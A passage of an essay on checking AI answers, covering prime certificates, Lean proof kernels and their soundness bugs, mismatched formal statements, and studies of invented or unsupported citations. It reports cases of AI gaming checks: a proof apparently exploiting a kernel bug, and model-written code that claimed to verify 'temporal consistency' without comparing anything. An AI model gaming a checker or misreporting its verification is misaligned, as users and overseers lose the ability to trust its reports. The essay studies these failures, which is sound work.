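The first 130 powers of 2 therefore all leave different remainders when divided by 131. Each of these remainders can be multiplied by a further power of 2 to leave 1. If a remainder shared a factor greater than 1 with 131, every multiple of it would leave a remainder with that same factor, so none could leave 1. None of the remainders therefore shares such a factor with 131. Only 130 remainders are possible apart from 0, so the powers of 2 produce every number from 1 to 130, and no number from 2 to 130 divides 131.

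The first line alone is not enough. 341 is not prime, since it is 11 × 31, yet 2^340 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341, because 2^10 = 3 × 341 + 1. 341 fails the full check because 2^170 also leaves a remainder of 1. But a failed check doesn't show that a number isn't prime. 3^65 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 131, so a model that offered powers of 3 would fail the check even though 131 is prime. The reader should then reject the evidence without concluding that the answer is wrong, as with the faulty witnesses of McConnell and colleagues.

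For a number as small as 131, dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 is quicker, but the certificate is useful for long numbers. With repeated squaring, calculating one power for a 300-digit number takes at most about 2,000 multiplications, while trial division could take around 10^150 divisions. Finding the certificate is harder than checking it, because it requires factorising the number one less than the prime, which can take a lot of computing. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate of this kind.

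### A larger prime, in four stages

In Bowers and Ludäscher's example, the sceptical user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the number 474,397,531 and kept demanding better grounds. The model first said the number was prime and wrote a one-line program that tried every possible divisor up to about 21,781. The program was correct, but a user who couldn't read it had to trust it.

The model then supplied a certificate that used powers of 46,305,020 instead of powers of 2. The number just below the candidate is 474,397,530 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³. To check the certificate, the user has to calculate five powers, which takes fewer than 300 multiplications in all, and confirm that 251 is prime. Bowers and Ludäscher suggest that a pocket calculator is enough, but the products have up to 18 digits, so most people would need a program that handles long numbers exactly.

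In the third stage, the user accepted the arithmetic but asked why it proved anything. The model explained in prose, with an argument much like the one for 131. Bowers and Ludäscher warn that such an explanation can still be ambiguous or include things the model made up. In the last stage, the model wrote the certificate, the theory behind it and the conclusion in Lean's formal language, and Lean checked them.

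A computer can try every divisor of a number this size in an instant, so nobody needed the certificate here. The example still shows how little a user has to take on trust from the model by the end, because a program can now check the theory, which was the weakest part of the third stage.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean does this with a *kernel*, a small program that must approve every step. If the kernel works properly, any formal statement whose proof it approves follows from the axioms, the starting assumptions.

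Readers can check which axioms a proof relies on. Lean proofs normally use three standard ones, but a careless or dishonest author could add another that assumes the difficult part, or leave in *sorry*, a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze about ten proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026, reports that the main files contained no extra axioms or placeholders, and that anyone can repeat the check. The standard axioms are about as good a set of agreed premises as any subject has, because most mathematicians accept set theory, and Hales cites a 1997 result that set theory and a close relative of Lean's logic can each be translated into the other, given some additional assumptions about very large sets.

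But the kernel is a program, and programs contain mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with help from AI. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains that the proof exploited a programming mistake in the kernel and an unrelated mistake in a week-old copy of nanoda. He says that the underlying theory was sound and that the developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

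Separate mistakes in two checkers would rarely let the same invalid proof through by accident, but a model searching for any proof that passes may find one that both wrongly accept. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a public report of the mistake in nanoda.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. These mistakes were found by deliberately searching for bugs, so they don't quite answer Paulson's point about false proofs in actual use, but they show that a second checker can catch mistakes in the first.

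Lean now comes with four additional kernels, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One has a formal proof that it will never accept a contradiction, provided set theory contains none. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A sceptic must therefore still trust the official kernel, the compilers and the computers that run them. But a user who runs all the kernels on one proof relies on very little that could plausibly be wrong.

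### What the formal statement means

The greater risk is that the kernel has checked a different statement from the one the reader has in mind. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a test of 26 Lean files behind a website's claims of machine-checked results. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the website claimed more than the files proved.

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians learning Lean, describes how someone could easily misstate Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c solve a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. A version that covers all of Lean's "natural numbers", which include 0, is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

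Somebody would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the Lean version covered only values of n divisible by 4, a case Fermat settled in the seventeenth century, it would be true, and every kernel would accept a proof of it.

An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original in minutes. Experts have checked the more than 100,000 definitions in Lean's shared library, but research often needs others. The Xena Project found that one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the problem. Anyone checking that statement has to read those lines or trust whoever wrote them.

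### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 others, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

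According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. This is consistent with formal proof catching errors, since Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign. But it is weak statistical evidence, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake, which would have had about a 55% chance of falling among the manuscripts without code if placed at random.

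Lean code also doesn't always check a paper's main result. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code would have been misled about roughly one theorem in eight.

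The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that solutions of the equations for fluid flow can break down. An AI system had translated the result into Lean. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof. A translating system succeeds if the kernel accepts its code, so it may depart from the written argument.

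The kernel may never have checked a particular step in the written proof. That matters to a mathematician who plans to borrow the step, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement is right. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their result concerns programs that must handle all possible texts, so a person can still compare one theorem with its translation.

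### An error in a 15,000-page proof

Human proofs also benefit from this kind of checking. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, totalling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete Lean version. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

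*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the team found a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification, and used a different argument. In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, John D. Cook (2026) writes that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Mathematicians had relied on the flawed proof until a checker whose results don't depend on their reputations exposed the error.

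The formal version's weak point is that its final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. According to the Xena Project post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition left a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that let in too much would make the theorem weaker, and the proof could still pass.

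Few readers could run the check themselves. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, the same author tried to check them and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Everyone else who believes the result relies on the testimony of people who ran the check, though any of several independent groups could expose a false report by running the same files.

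### How small errors add up in prose

Most arguments are never checked by a proof assistant's kernel. OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems in February 2026 and published the model's proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

Long arguments are vulnerable even when each step is very reliable. Suppose a derivation has 20 steps, each independently 99% likely to be right. The chance that all of them are right is

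0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

or 82%. With 100 steps it falls to 37%. To be 95% sure of all 20 steps, a reader would need an error rate of about one step in 390.

Real errors are often connected, since one misreading of the question can make ten steps wrong. If errors cluster like this, more arguments contain none, so 82% is a low estimate. A wrong step also doesn't always make the conclusion wrong, as the Unbalanced Group Theorem shows.

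Even an imperfect check helps a lot. If a check catches nine out of ten wrong steps and never flags a correct one, a 20-step argument that passes has a 98% chance of being free of errors. But this assumes that the check catches every kind of error equally well.

### Programs that check steps

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that checks one kind of step, equations, while a model works on a mathematics problem. The program tests each equation by substituting numbers into both sides. If the results differ, it interrupts the model, points out the mismatch and lets the model continue from there. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and doesn't use another language model.

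The test covered 2,700 problems and three fairly small models. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0%, and the weakest model's from 23.4% to 24.8%. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on answers in which the program found an error, and hardly changed on the rest. This suggests that the gain came from catching errors rather than from a side effect of the interruptions.

The best model still got 32% of its answers wrong. The checker tests each equation alone, without using the question, so it cannot detect a misread problem, a bad strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise. It also misses mistakes stated in words rather than equations. In the stroke answer, it could catch the error if a model wrote 1 / 0.012 = 38, but not if the model started from a false figure of 30%.

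*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) checks whole arguments. A student types a proof or uploads a photograph of a handwritten one. Language models translate it into Lean, Lean's kernel checks the translation, and the system shows the result in ordinary language beside each of the student's steps. Guo and colleagues studied it with 23 participants during a university mathematics course.

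Guo and colleagues wanted LeanSide to follow the student's own reasoning, including its mistakes. A translator that aims only for code that compiles might silently repair a bad step, and the student would then see a faulty argument approved. LeanSide therefore shows its interpretation of each step. The kernel checks the logic, but Guo and colleagues say that users can trust the feedback only after confirming that the interpretation is what they meant.

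LeanSide marks a verified claim green and an unverified one yellow. It always marks an assumption green, because students may assume whatever they like. This suits a mathematics exercise, but in a medical or legal argument it would mark an assumption such as "the drug cuts the risk of stroke by 30%" green even if no one had checked it against the trial report.

### A court case with 40 arguments

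Bowers and Ludäscher also tried their approach on a US Supreme Court case, *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*. Deborah Laufer, who tests whether businesses comply with disability law, had sued a hotel company because its reservation website lacked accessibility information. The question was whether she could sue when she had never intended to stay at the hotel. The Court dismissed the case in 2023 without deciding that question, so there is no ruling to compare the model's work with.

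The model first gave a short opinion that Laufer probably could sue. When questioned further, it listed the filing dates of four briefs and quoted passages in which the two sides contradicted each other. It then turned 164 pages of briefs into a network of 40 arguments, with 52 links showing where one argument attacks another and 40 showing where one supports another.

The user asked for code to verify that the network was logically coherent. The code confirmed that both ends of all 92 links were arguments on the list. This check catches links to arguments that don't exist, but little else. Someone could relabel every attack as a support and every support as an attack, or replace all 40 arguments with nonsense, and the check would still pass.

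The code also printed a message saying that it had verified "temporal consistency", meaning that no argument answered a brief that had not yet been filed. In fact, it had only looked up which brief each argument came from, and it printed the message without comparing anything. It also listed the briefs in the wrong order, putting the disability organisations' brief, filed on 9 August, before Laufer's, filed on 2 August. Bowers and Ludäscher invite curious readers to decide for themselves whether the check can be trusted, which suggests that they knew about the problem. Yet they describe the network as "machine-checked" in their summary of the case.

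The model's output included a caveat that legal accuracy would need an expert. But it also used the count of 19 arguments against Laufer's right to sue and 21 in favour as a sign of a close case. Those are only the numbers of arguments the model had extracted from each side's briefs, so a lawyer who split one argument into five would have changed the balance without making the case any stronger.

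The network could still help a lawyer find where the two sides disagree, and a reader can look up the quotations. The problem was that the model wrote both the evidence and the test of it. In the prime number example, the final test was Lean's kernel, which the model had no part in writing. No comparable program exists for deciding whether one reading of a precedent is better than another.

### How much can take a checkable form

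Software probably comes closest to mathematics. In a talk titled *Lean*, De Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI system rewrote zlib, a data compression library, in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Someone still has to specify what "correct" means, but the specification is usually much shorter than the program. Most software has only tests, which cover the cases someone thought to include.

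In science, readers can check the calculations and, if the investigators publish their data, rerun the analysis. But a proof can't establish that the observations are correct. A kernel could confirm every statistical step in the stroke trial even if the investigators had miscounted the strokes. Whether the trial's result applies to other people would also remain a matter of judgement.

Parts of law look more like mathematics than the Laufer case does. Guo and colleagues point to existing systems that express tax rules, legal rules and clinical guidance in formal terms. Suppose a tax rule grants an allowance to anyone who earns less than 50,000 and works from home on at least 100 days a year. A program can confirm that someone who earns 43,000 and works from home on 112 days qualifies, but it can't settle the sort of question people go to court over, such as whether answering emails at the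 kitchen table before leaving for the office counts as a day of working from home.

A program can usually check even less of everyday advice. Whether to take the stroke drug depends on its side effects, its cost and how much the person dreads a stroke, and the last of these can't be derived. Still, checking the small formal part of an answer can show the reader what else to check, which in the stroke answer is the sources for the 4% and the 30%.

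## Do the cited sources support the claims?

A calculator can take the reader of the stroke answer from 4% and 30% to 83, but the 30% is only as good as the trial behind it. The model's citation of that trial could fail in four ways:

- The trial doesn't exist.
- The link leads to a real page about something else, such as a different drug.
- The page is about the right drug but doesn't give a 30% reduction in strokes.
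- The report gives exactly that figure, but the figure is wrong.

Some of these failures take much more work to detect than others. A search of a trial register will usually show whether the trial exists, and a glance at its page shows what it is about. Checking whether the trial supports the claim requires reading the report carefully, and finding out that the report is wrong requires other evidence.

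Lawyers have much the same problem. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that a free look-up tool can catch a case that doesn't exist, but only a careful read can catch a real case that doesn't support the point. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who fixed only the easier problem, removing invented quotation marks from a brief but keeping the false statements of law. To catch a case that a later court has overturned, lawyers use a *citator*, a service that tracks what happened to each decision afterwards.

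### References that do not exist

*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the rate of invented references ranged from 14% to 95% between models. The rate was about 28% for publications dated 2000 and 99% for those dated 2025. The models correctly judged whether a citation was real 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Many faulty references are to real papers. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* describes a check of 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave for recommendations in orthopaedics. The model invented 7% of them and got every detail right in 49%. The other 44% or so had at least one wrong detail, most often the paper's catalogue number.

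The reliability of a system's references also depends on its design. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a small medical comparison, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical service, but judged 13 of DeepSeek's 39 to be fabricated.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web links from ten systems and found that between 5% and 18% did not open. They counted a failed link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, the systems invented 3% to 13% of their links, but the archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may have existed. When three models could test their own links with a short program, the share of confirmed broken links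 fell below 1%, though the program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links. Developers can therefore fix much of this problem, at least for web links.

People are publishing invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against catalogues of academic work. Some genuine references fail this check because of typing errors or gaps in the catalogues, so the researchers counted only the increase in failures since language models came into wide use. By August 2025, the increase was 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the four archives studied, and 1.9% in the fourth, SSRN, which holds papers in the social sciences and law. The researchers estimate that the four archives took in nearly 147,000 invented references in 2025. Among biology papers posted online before journal publication, 85% of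 the invented references remained in the published version.

Fabricated references are rare but becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* which found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained at least one such reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

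An invented reference can also pass a check. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 13 invented references in 50 surveys of language model research. Nine combined details from real papers with made-up details. Two had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so anyone who looked it up would have found a real paper on the right subject.

The number of new court cases involving AI-invented material may be falling. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. By late November 2026 it had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second,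 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't think the total is high, all things considered.

The 1,390 cases from 2026 and the earlier 712 add up to 2,102, so Charlotin probably added more than 200 older cases after the December count. He may also add more cases from 2026 later, which would raise the recent figures.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

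A working link is little evidence that the page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports in response to 130 research questions. An ordinary program split each report into sentences and matched the sentences with their citations. Each pair then went through three tests:

- *Link:* does the page open?
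- *Relevance:* does a language model judge that the page and the sentence are about the same topic?
- *Fact check:* does a language model judge that the page supports the facts in the sentence, or is at least consistent with them? A claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant. But only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of claims passed the fact check. Three open models scored between 24% and 51%, and usually failed to produce a cited report.

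Readers can't assume that a relevant page supports the claim it is cited for. With GPT-5.4, 94% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 48% of the claims passed the fact check. A reader who opened one of its links and found a page on the right subject would have had only about an even chance of finding support for the claim.

Onweller and colleagues gave two models different limits on *tool calls*, the requests a model makes to search tools, and found that fewer claims passed the fact check when the models searched more.

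| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up facts when they had too many sources to combine. Alternatively, a model that searches more may make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. A report based on two tool calls probably contains few citations, so the figures in the top row may be less certain than the rest.

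The study has other limits. A language model judged the citations, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its fact-check verdicts by hand. For the relevance test, they gave the model at most 5,000 characters of each page. The paper doesn't mention a similar cutoff for the fact check, but if there was one, the model would have missed any support further down the page. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it wasn't meant to cover them.

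A claim that failed the fact check could still have been true. The 39% to 77% range is an estimate of how often a reader could confirm a claim from the cited page, not of how often the models were right.

### Overstated conclusions in newer models

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) used a different test on some of the better models released since then. They checked whether each report's cited documents, taken together, justified the strength of its main conclusions. One AI agent collected passages that supported a conclusion, and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, where 3 or more meant a material overstatement.

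Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because a person who rescored a sample gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the scoring model had rated that high. We also can't tell from these figures whether models have improved since Onweller and colleagues' study, because that study compared individual sentences with individual pages.

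Part of the problem is that the models rarely open the pages they cite. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from extracts in the search results, which were typically under 600 characters long. An extract that short could include the finding that a drug cut strokes by 30% but omit that everyone in the trial had already had a stroke.

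Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of conclusions that materially overstated the evidence fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped less.

### Where the errors enter

Some research systems divide the work between several AI agents. Searchers find and summarise pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in three open-source systems of this kind. In the best of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation. In the other two, the figures were 28.5% and 7.1%.

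The agents had error rates between 1% and 15% when they worked on one document at a time. In AI-Q, the error rate was 62% for summaries that covered all the results of a search, and 71% for the researchers' notes. This fits the finding that citations get worse as a model searches more.

The orchestrator made fewer mistakes than the researchers, but about 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with it, because much of what the researchers write never reaches the final report. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors in those reports were citation mistakes rather than invented claims. Its notes supported the claim, but either the notes gave no source or the orchestrator left out some or all of the citations. A reader who finds that a cited page doesn't support a claim would therefore often be wrong to conclude that the orchestrator invented it.

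When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes, the share of supported claims rose slightly, from 64.5% to 69.7%, on a larger set of questions.

### Do models notice bad sources?

An accurate citation is little use if the source is wrong, so a model that combines several sources needs to recognise the bad ones. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran more than a million trials on six models to see whether they do. In each trial, the model read an invented workplace chat in which four sources discussed a figure, usually disagreeing, and then gave its own estimate.

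In one scenario, an analyst reported that a company had kept about 75% of its customers, based on a sample of 2,400. The analyst gave a 95% confidence interval, a range that reflects the uncertainty due to chance, of 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual formula for the width of such an interval is

2 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate and n is the sample size. With a rate of 75% and 2,400 customers, the interval should be about 3.5 percentage points wide. The analyst's was 0.06 points wide, which would take a sample of about 8 million.

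When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a plausible description of the method moved the models' estimates towards the analyst's, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further shift. A careful reader would have given the impossible statistics no extra weight, and might have started to doubt the analyst.

The models could often find the fault when Pradhan and Goley showed them the claim alone and asked for a statistical review. All six nearly always identified the impossible interval. But none identified a subtler fault in a marketing example more than 23% of the time, and all six also criticised every valid claim they reviewed. Noticing the fault didn't always change a model's estimate. In one reasoning trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the interval as unrealistically precise but still gave the analyst "significant weight".

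Warnings helped only partly. After seeing a list of the exact checks to make, Claude Opus 4.5 relied much less on impossible statistics but also less on valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but reliance fell about twice as much for the impossible statistics, so the model partly distinguished the two. Two open models relied slightly more on the impossible statistics after seeing the list.

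A staged chat is simpler than a collection of trial reports, and newer models may do better. Still, readers shouldn't assume that a model has excluded bad evidence before combining the rest. They could ask it to review each important source separately, as long as they check any faults it reports, since it may find fault with good sources too.

### A primary source is also testimony

Even after the reader has found the 30% in the trial report, the figure is still the investigators' testimony about their own trial.

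Some primary sources are more than testimony. A written judgment can settle whether a court ruled for a tenant, because the judgment is the ruling. But its account of what the tenant did is still testimony.

Someone who demands a citation for the 30% still has to consider where the claim came from, though the question is now about the investigators rather than the model. The reader may want to know who paid them, whether they had a reason to exaggerate and how often later studies confirm trials like theirs. People who judge answers by checkable arguments and sources can't consistently dismiss questions of origin, because the value of a source depends partly on who wrote it.

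İlter's paper shows how a primary source can mislead. In the first version, from January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in the 50 surveys were untraceable, and treated this as evidence that models were inventing references. Anyone who quoted that figure would have accurately cited a real and relevant primary source. In November, İlter replaced it with a corrected count of 13 invented references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. The software used for the first version had garbled many genuine references while extracting them from PDF files, and had found no references in 16 of the surveys.

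People who hold the first position can reply that this is how sources should work. Every reader could see the same paper, and its author could answer questions about it. A reader asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of failures, which led İlter to re-examine the data and publish the correction. Readers could not ask a similar question about the forum post behind the model's "30%", because nobody outside the company knows which post it was. Even if the post's author corrected it, a model already trained on the old version would stay the same.

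Citations also greatly narrow the question of where an answer came from, because the reader has to assess one team of investigators instead of billions of documents whose influence on the answer is unknown. A reader who still has doubts can look for a second trial by different people.

This seems a strong reply, but the contrast isn't absolute. The developers of OLMo publish their training data, while investigators often keep patient records private, so a reader can't recount the strokes. Web pages also change and disappear. Rao and colleagues found that 6.6% of the links from OpenAI's research agent led to pages that had once existed but no longer opened. A public correction helps only people who see it, so someone who saved İlter's paper in January may still be quoting 17.0%.

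### Sources written by AI

A citation can accurately report a source that is itself false. Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote on Techdirt in June 2026 about a news site that had quoted five nonexistent experts from the group in two months. A model that cited one of those articles could give a working link to a relevant page containing the exact quotation, and the citation would pass all three of Onweller and colleagues' tests.

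Some people produce such pages for models to find. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026), a blog post, describes an audit by Trellner Research of three linked websites with 215,128 machine-made pages recommending software. According to the post, these sites had become the third-largest source of evidence behind product recommendations from Perplexity, an AI search service. These figures are secondhand, but companies have a clear incentive to produce such pages, since a model may recommend a product that appears on enough of them.

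Reports from well-known publishers can also contain material invented by AI. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, describes an example from one of the world's largest accounting firms.

AI-written pages can also make a model's mistake look like independent confirmation. Suppose a model learned the 30% figure from an advertisement, and a health website used that model to write an article about stroke drugs. A second model then cites the article. Its answer and its source agree, but both come from the advertisement.

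This doesn't mean that readers should reject a text because a program wrote it. AI agents wrote Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can check it. But to check an article's statement that a trial found a 30% reduction in strokes, a reader has to follow the citations back to the trial itself. If they end at an article with no source, the 30% figure is still unsupported.

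## Can readers tell a good argument from a bad one?

The first position works only if readers accept good arguments more often than bad ones. Someone who believes every tidy-looking derivation and every claim with a link is trusting the model without checking it. Programs can check formal proofs and some equations, but for most answers a person has to read the explanation and decide whether it is sound.

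### Measuring whether a justification helps

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines *error verifiability* as how well a model's justification, meaning whatever working or explanation the reader sees, enables the reader to judge whether the model's answer is correct. Counting correct verdicts would measure this poorly, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer will judge about 90% of them correctly without reading any of the explanations.

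Their score therefore weights four cases equally, based on whether the model is right and how a reader judges its answer when shown no justification.

| | Reader misjudges the bare answer | Reader judges the bare answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | Justification should expose the error | Justification should leave the reader's doubts intact |
| Model is right | Justification should win the reader over | Justification should not put the reader off |

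In each case, one finds the share of correct verdicts among readers who have seen the justification. The score is the average of the four shares:

v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

A reader who accepts everything scores 1 in both cases where the model is right and 0 in both cases where it is wrong. The average is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A perfect score is 1.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% of the time with it. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that justifications do harm, but they didn't noticeably help either. The students could often work out the problem for themselves. When language models acting as raters had to give an instant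 verdict, justifications raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%, but the models also reached 85% without a justification if they could reason briefly first.

The researchers then used three language models in place of human raters, since their verdicts agreed moderately well with the students'. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores, mostly because the raters missed more of their errors. When one small model answered school arithmetic questions, raters who had seen its justifications caught 72% of the wrong answers that were hard to spot without them. This fell to 60% after the model went through a stage of post-training that rewards preferred responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage makes all responses more fluent, including the wrong ones.

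Another possible explanation is that a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are harder to catch no matter how it explains them. The four-way average corrects for only part of this. Readers may still be better off with the more accurate model. If one model is wrong 20% of the time and readers catch 70% of its errors, 6% of its answers are undetected errors. If another is wrong 5% of the time and readers catch only half of its errors, 2.5% of its answers are undetected errors.

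Rewriting the justifications in a clearer or more formal style didn't reliably help, and on school arithmetic it lowered the scores. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers the model was least sure of worked no better than adding them to every answer. Two methods did help, and both brought in outside information. For mathematics, a program compared the response with other responses to the same question and rewrote the working to point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. The gains were about 0.02 to 0.09 on the 0 to 1 scale.

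### Noticing errors in an explanation

The students in that study were judging answers, and a person can reject a wrong answer without finding the faulty step. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice the fault itself. Each of 800 online workers read one AI-written explanation of why the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable or unacceptable. Some explanations were sound. The researchers had edited the others to leave out a step or premise, include a contradiction, or mention something that wasn't in the picture or text.

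When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69.0% of readers noticed the contradictions and 66.3% noticed the inventions, but only 39.4% noticed the omissions. When the explanations had no error, 15.5% still reported one.

Suppose half of all explanations contain a contradiction and the rest are sound. Based on these figures, if a reader finds nothing wrong with an explanation, the chance that it contains a contradiction falls from 50% to 27%. If half contain an omission instead, the chance of an omission falls only to 42%, so the reader's approval provides hardly any reassurance.

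People who missed an error in an explanation agreed with the model's verdict almost as much as people who read a sound one. People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error, though we can't tell from the study whether agreeing made them less careful or finding an error made them disagree.

Readers also reported fewer errors when explanations sounded more confident. They reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their trust in the model hardly changed. These percentages appear to include sound explanations, so readers of confident explanations may have raised fewer false alarms as well as missed more real errors.

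Moral judgement is a hard test because people often have firm opinions before they read the explanation, and they can't look up the right answer. Some participants may also have thought a missing step too obvious to state. Checking the division in the stroke answer is much easier, but deciding whether a trial's patients are like the reader, or whether a precedent applies, is closer to what Park and colleagues tested.

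### Citations that few people open

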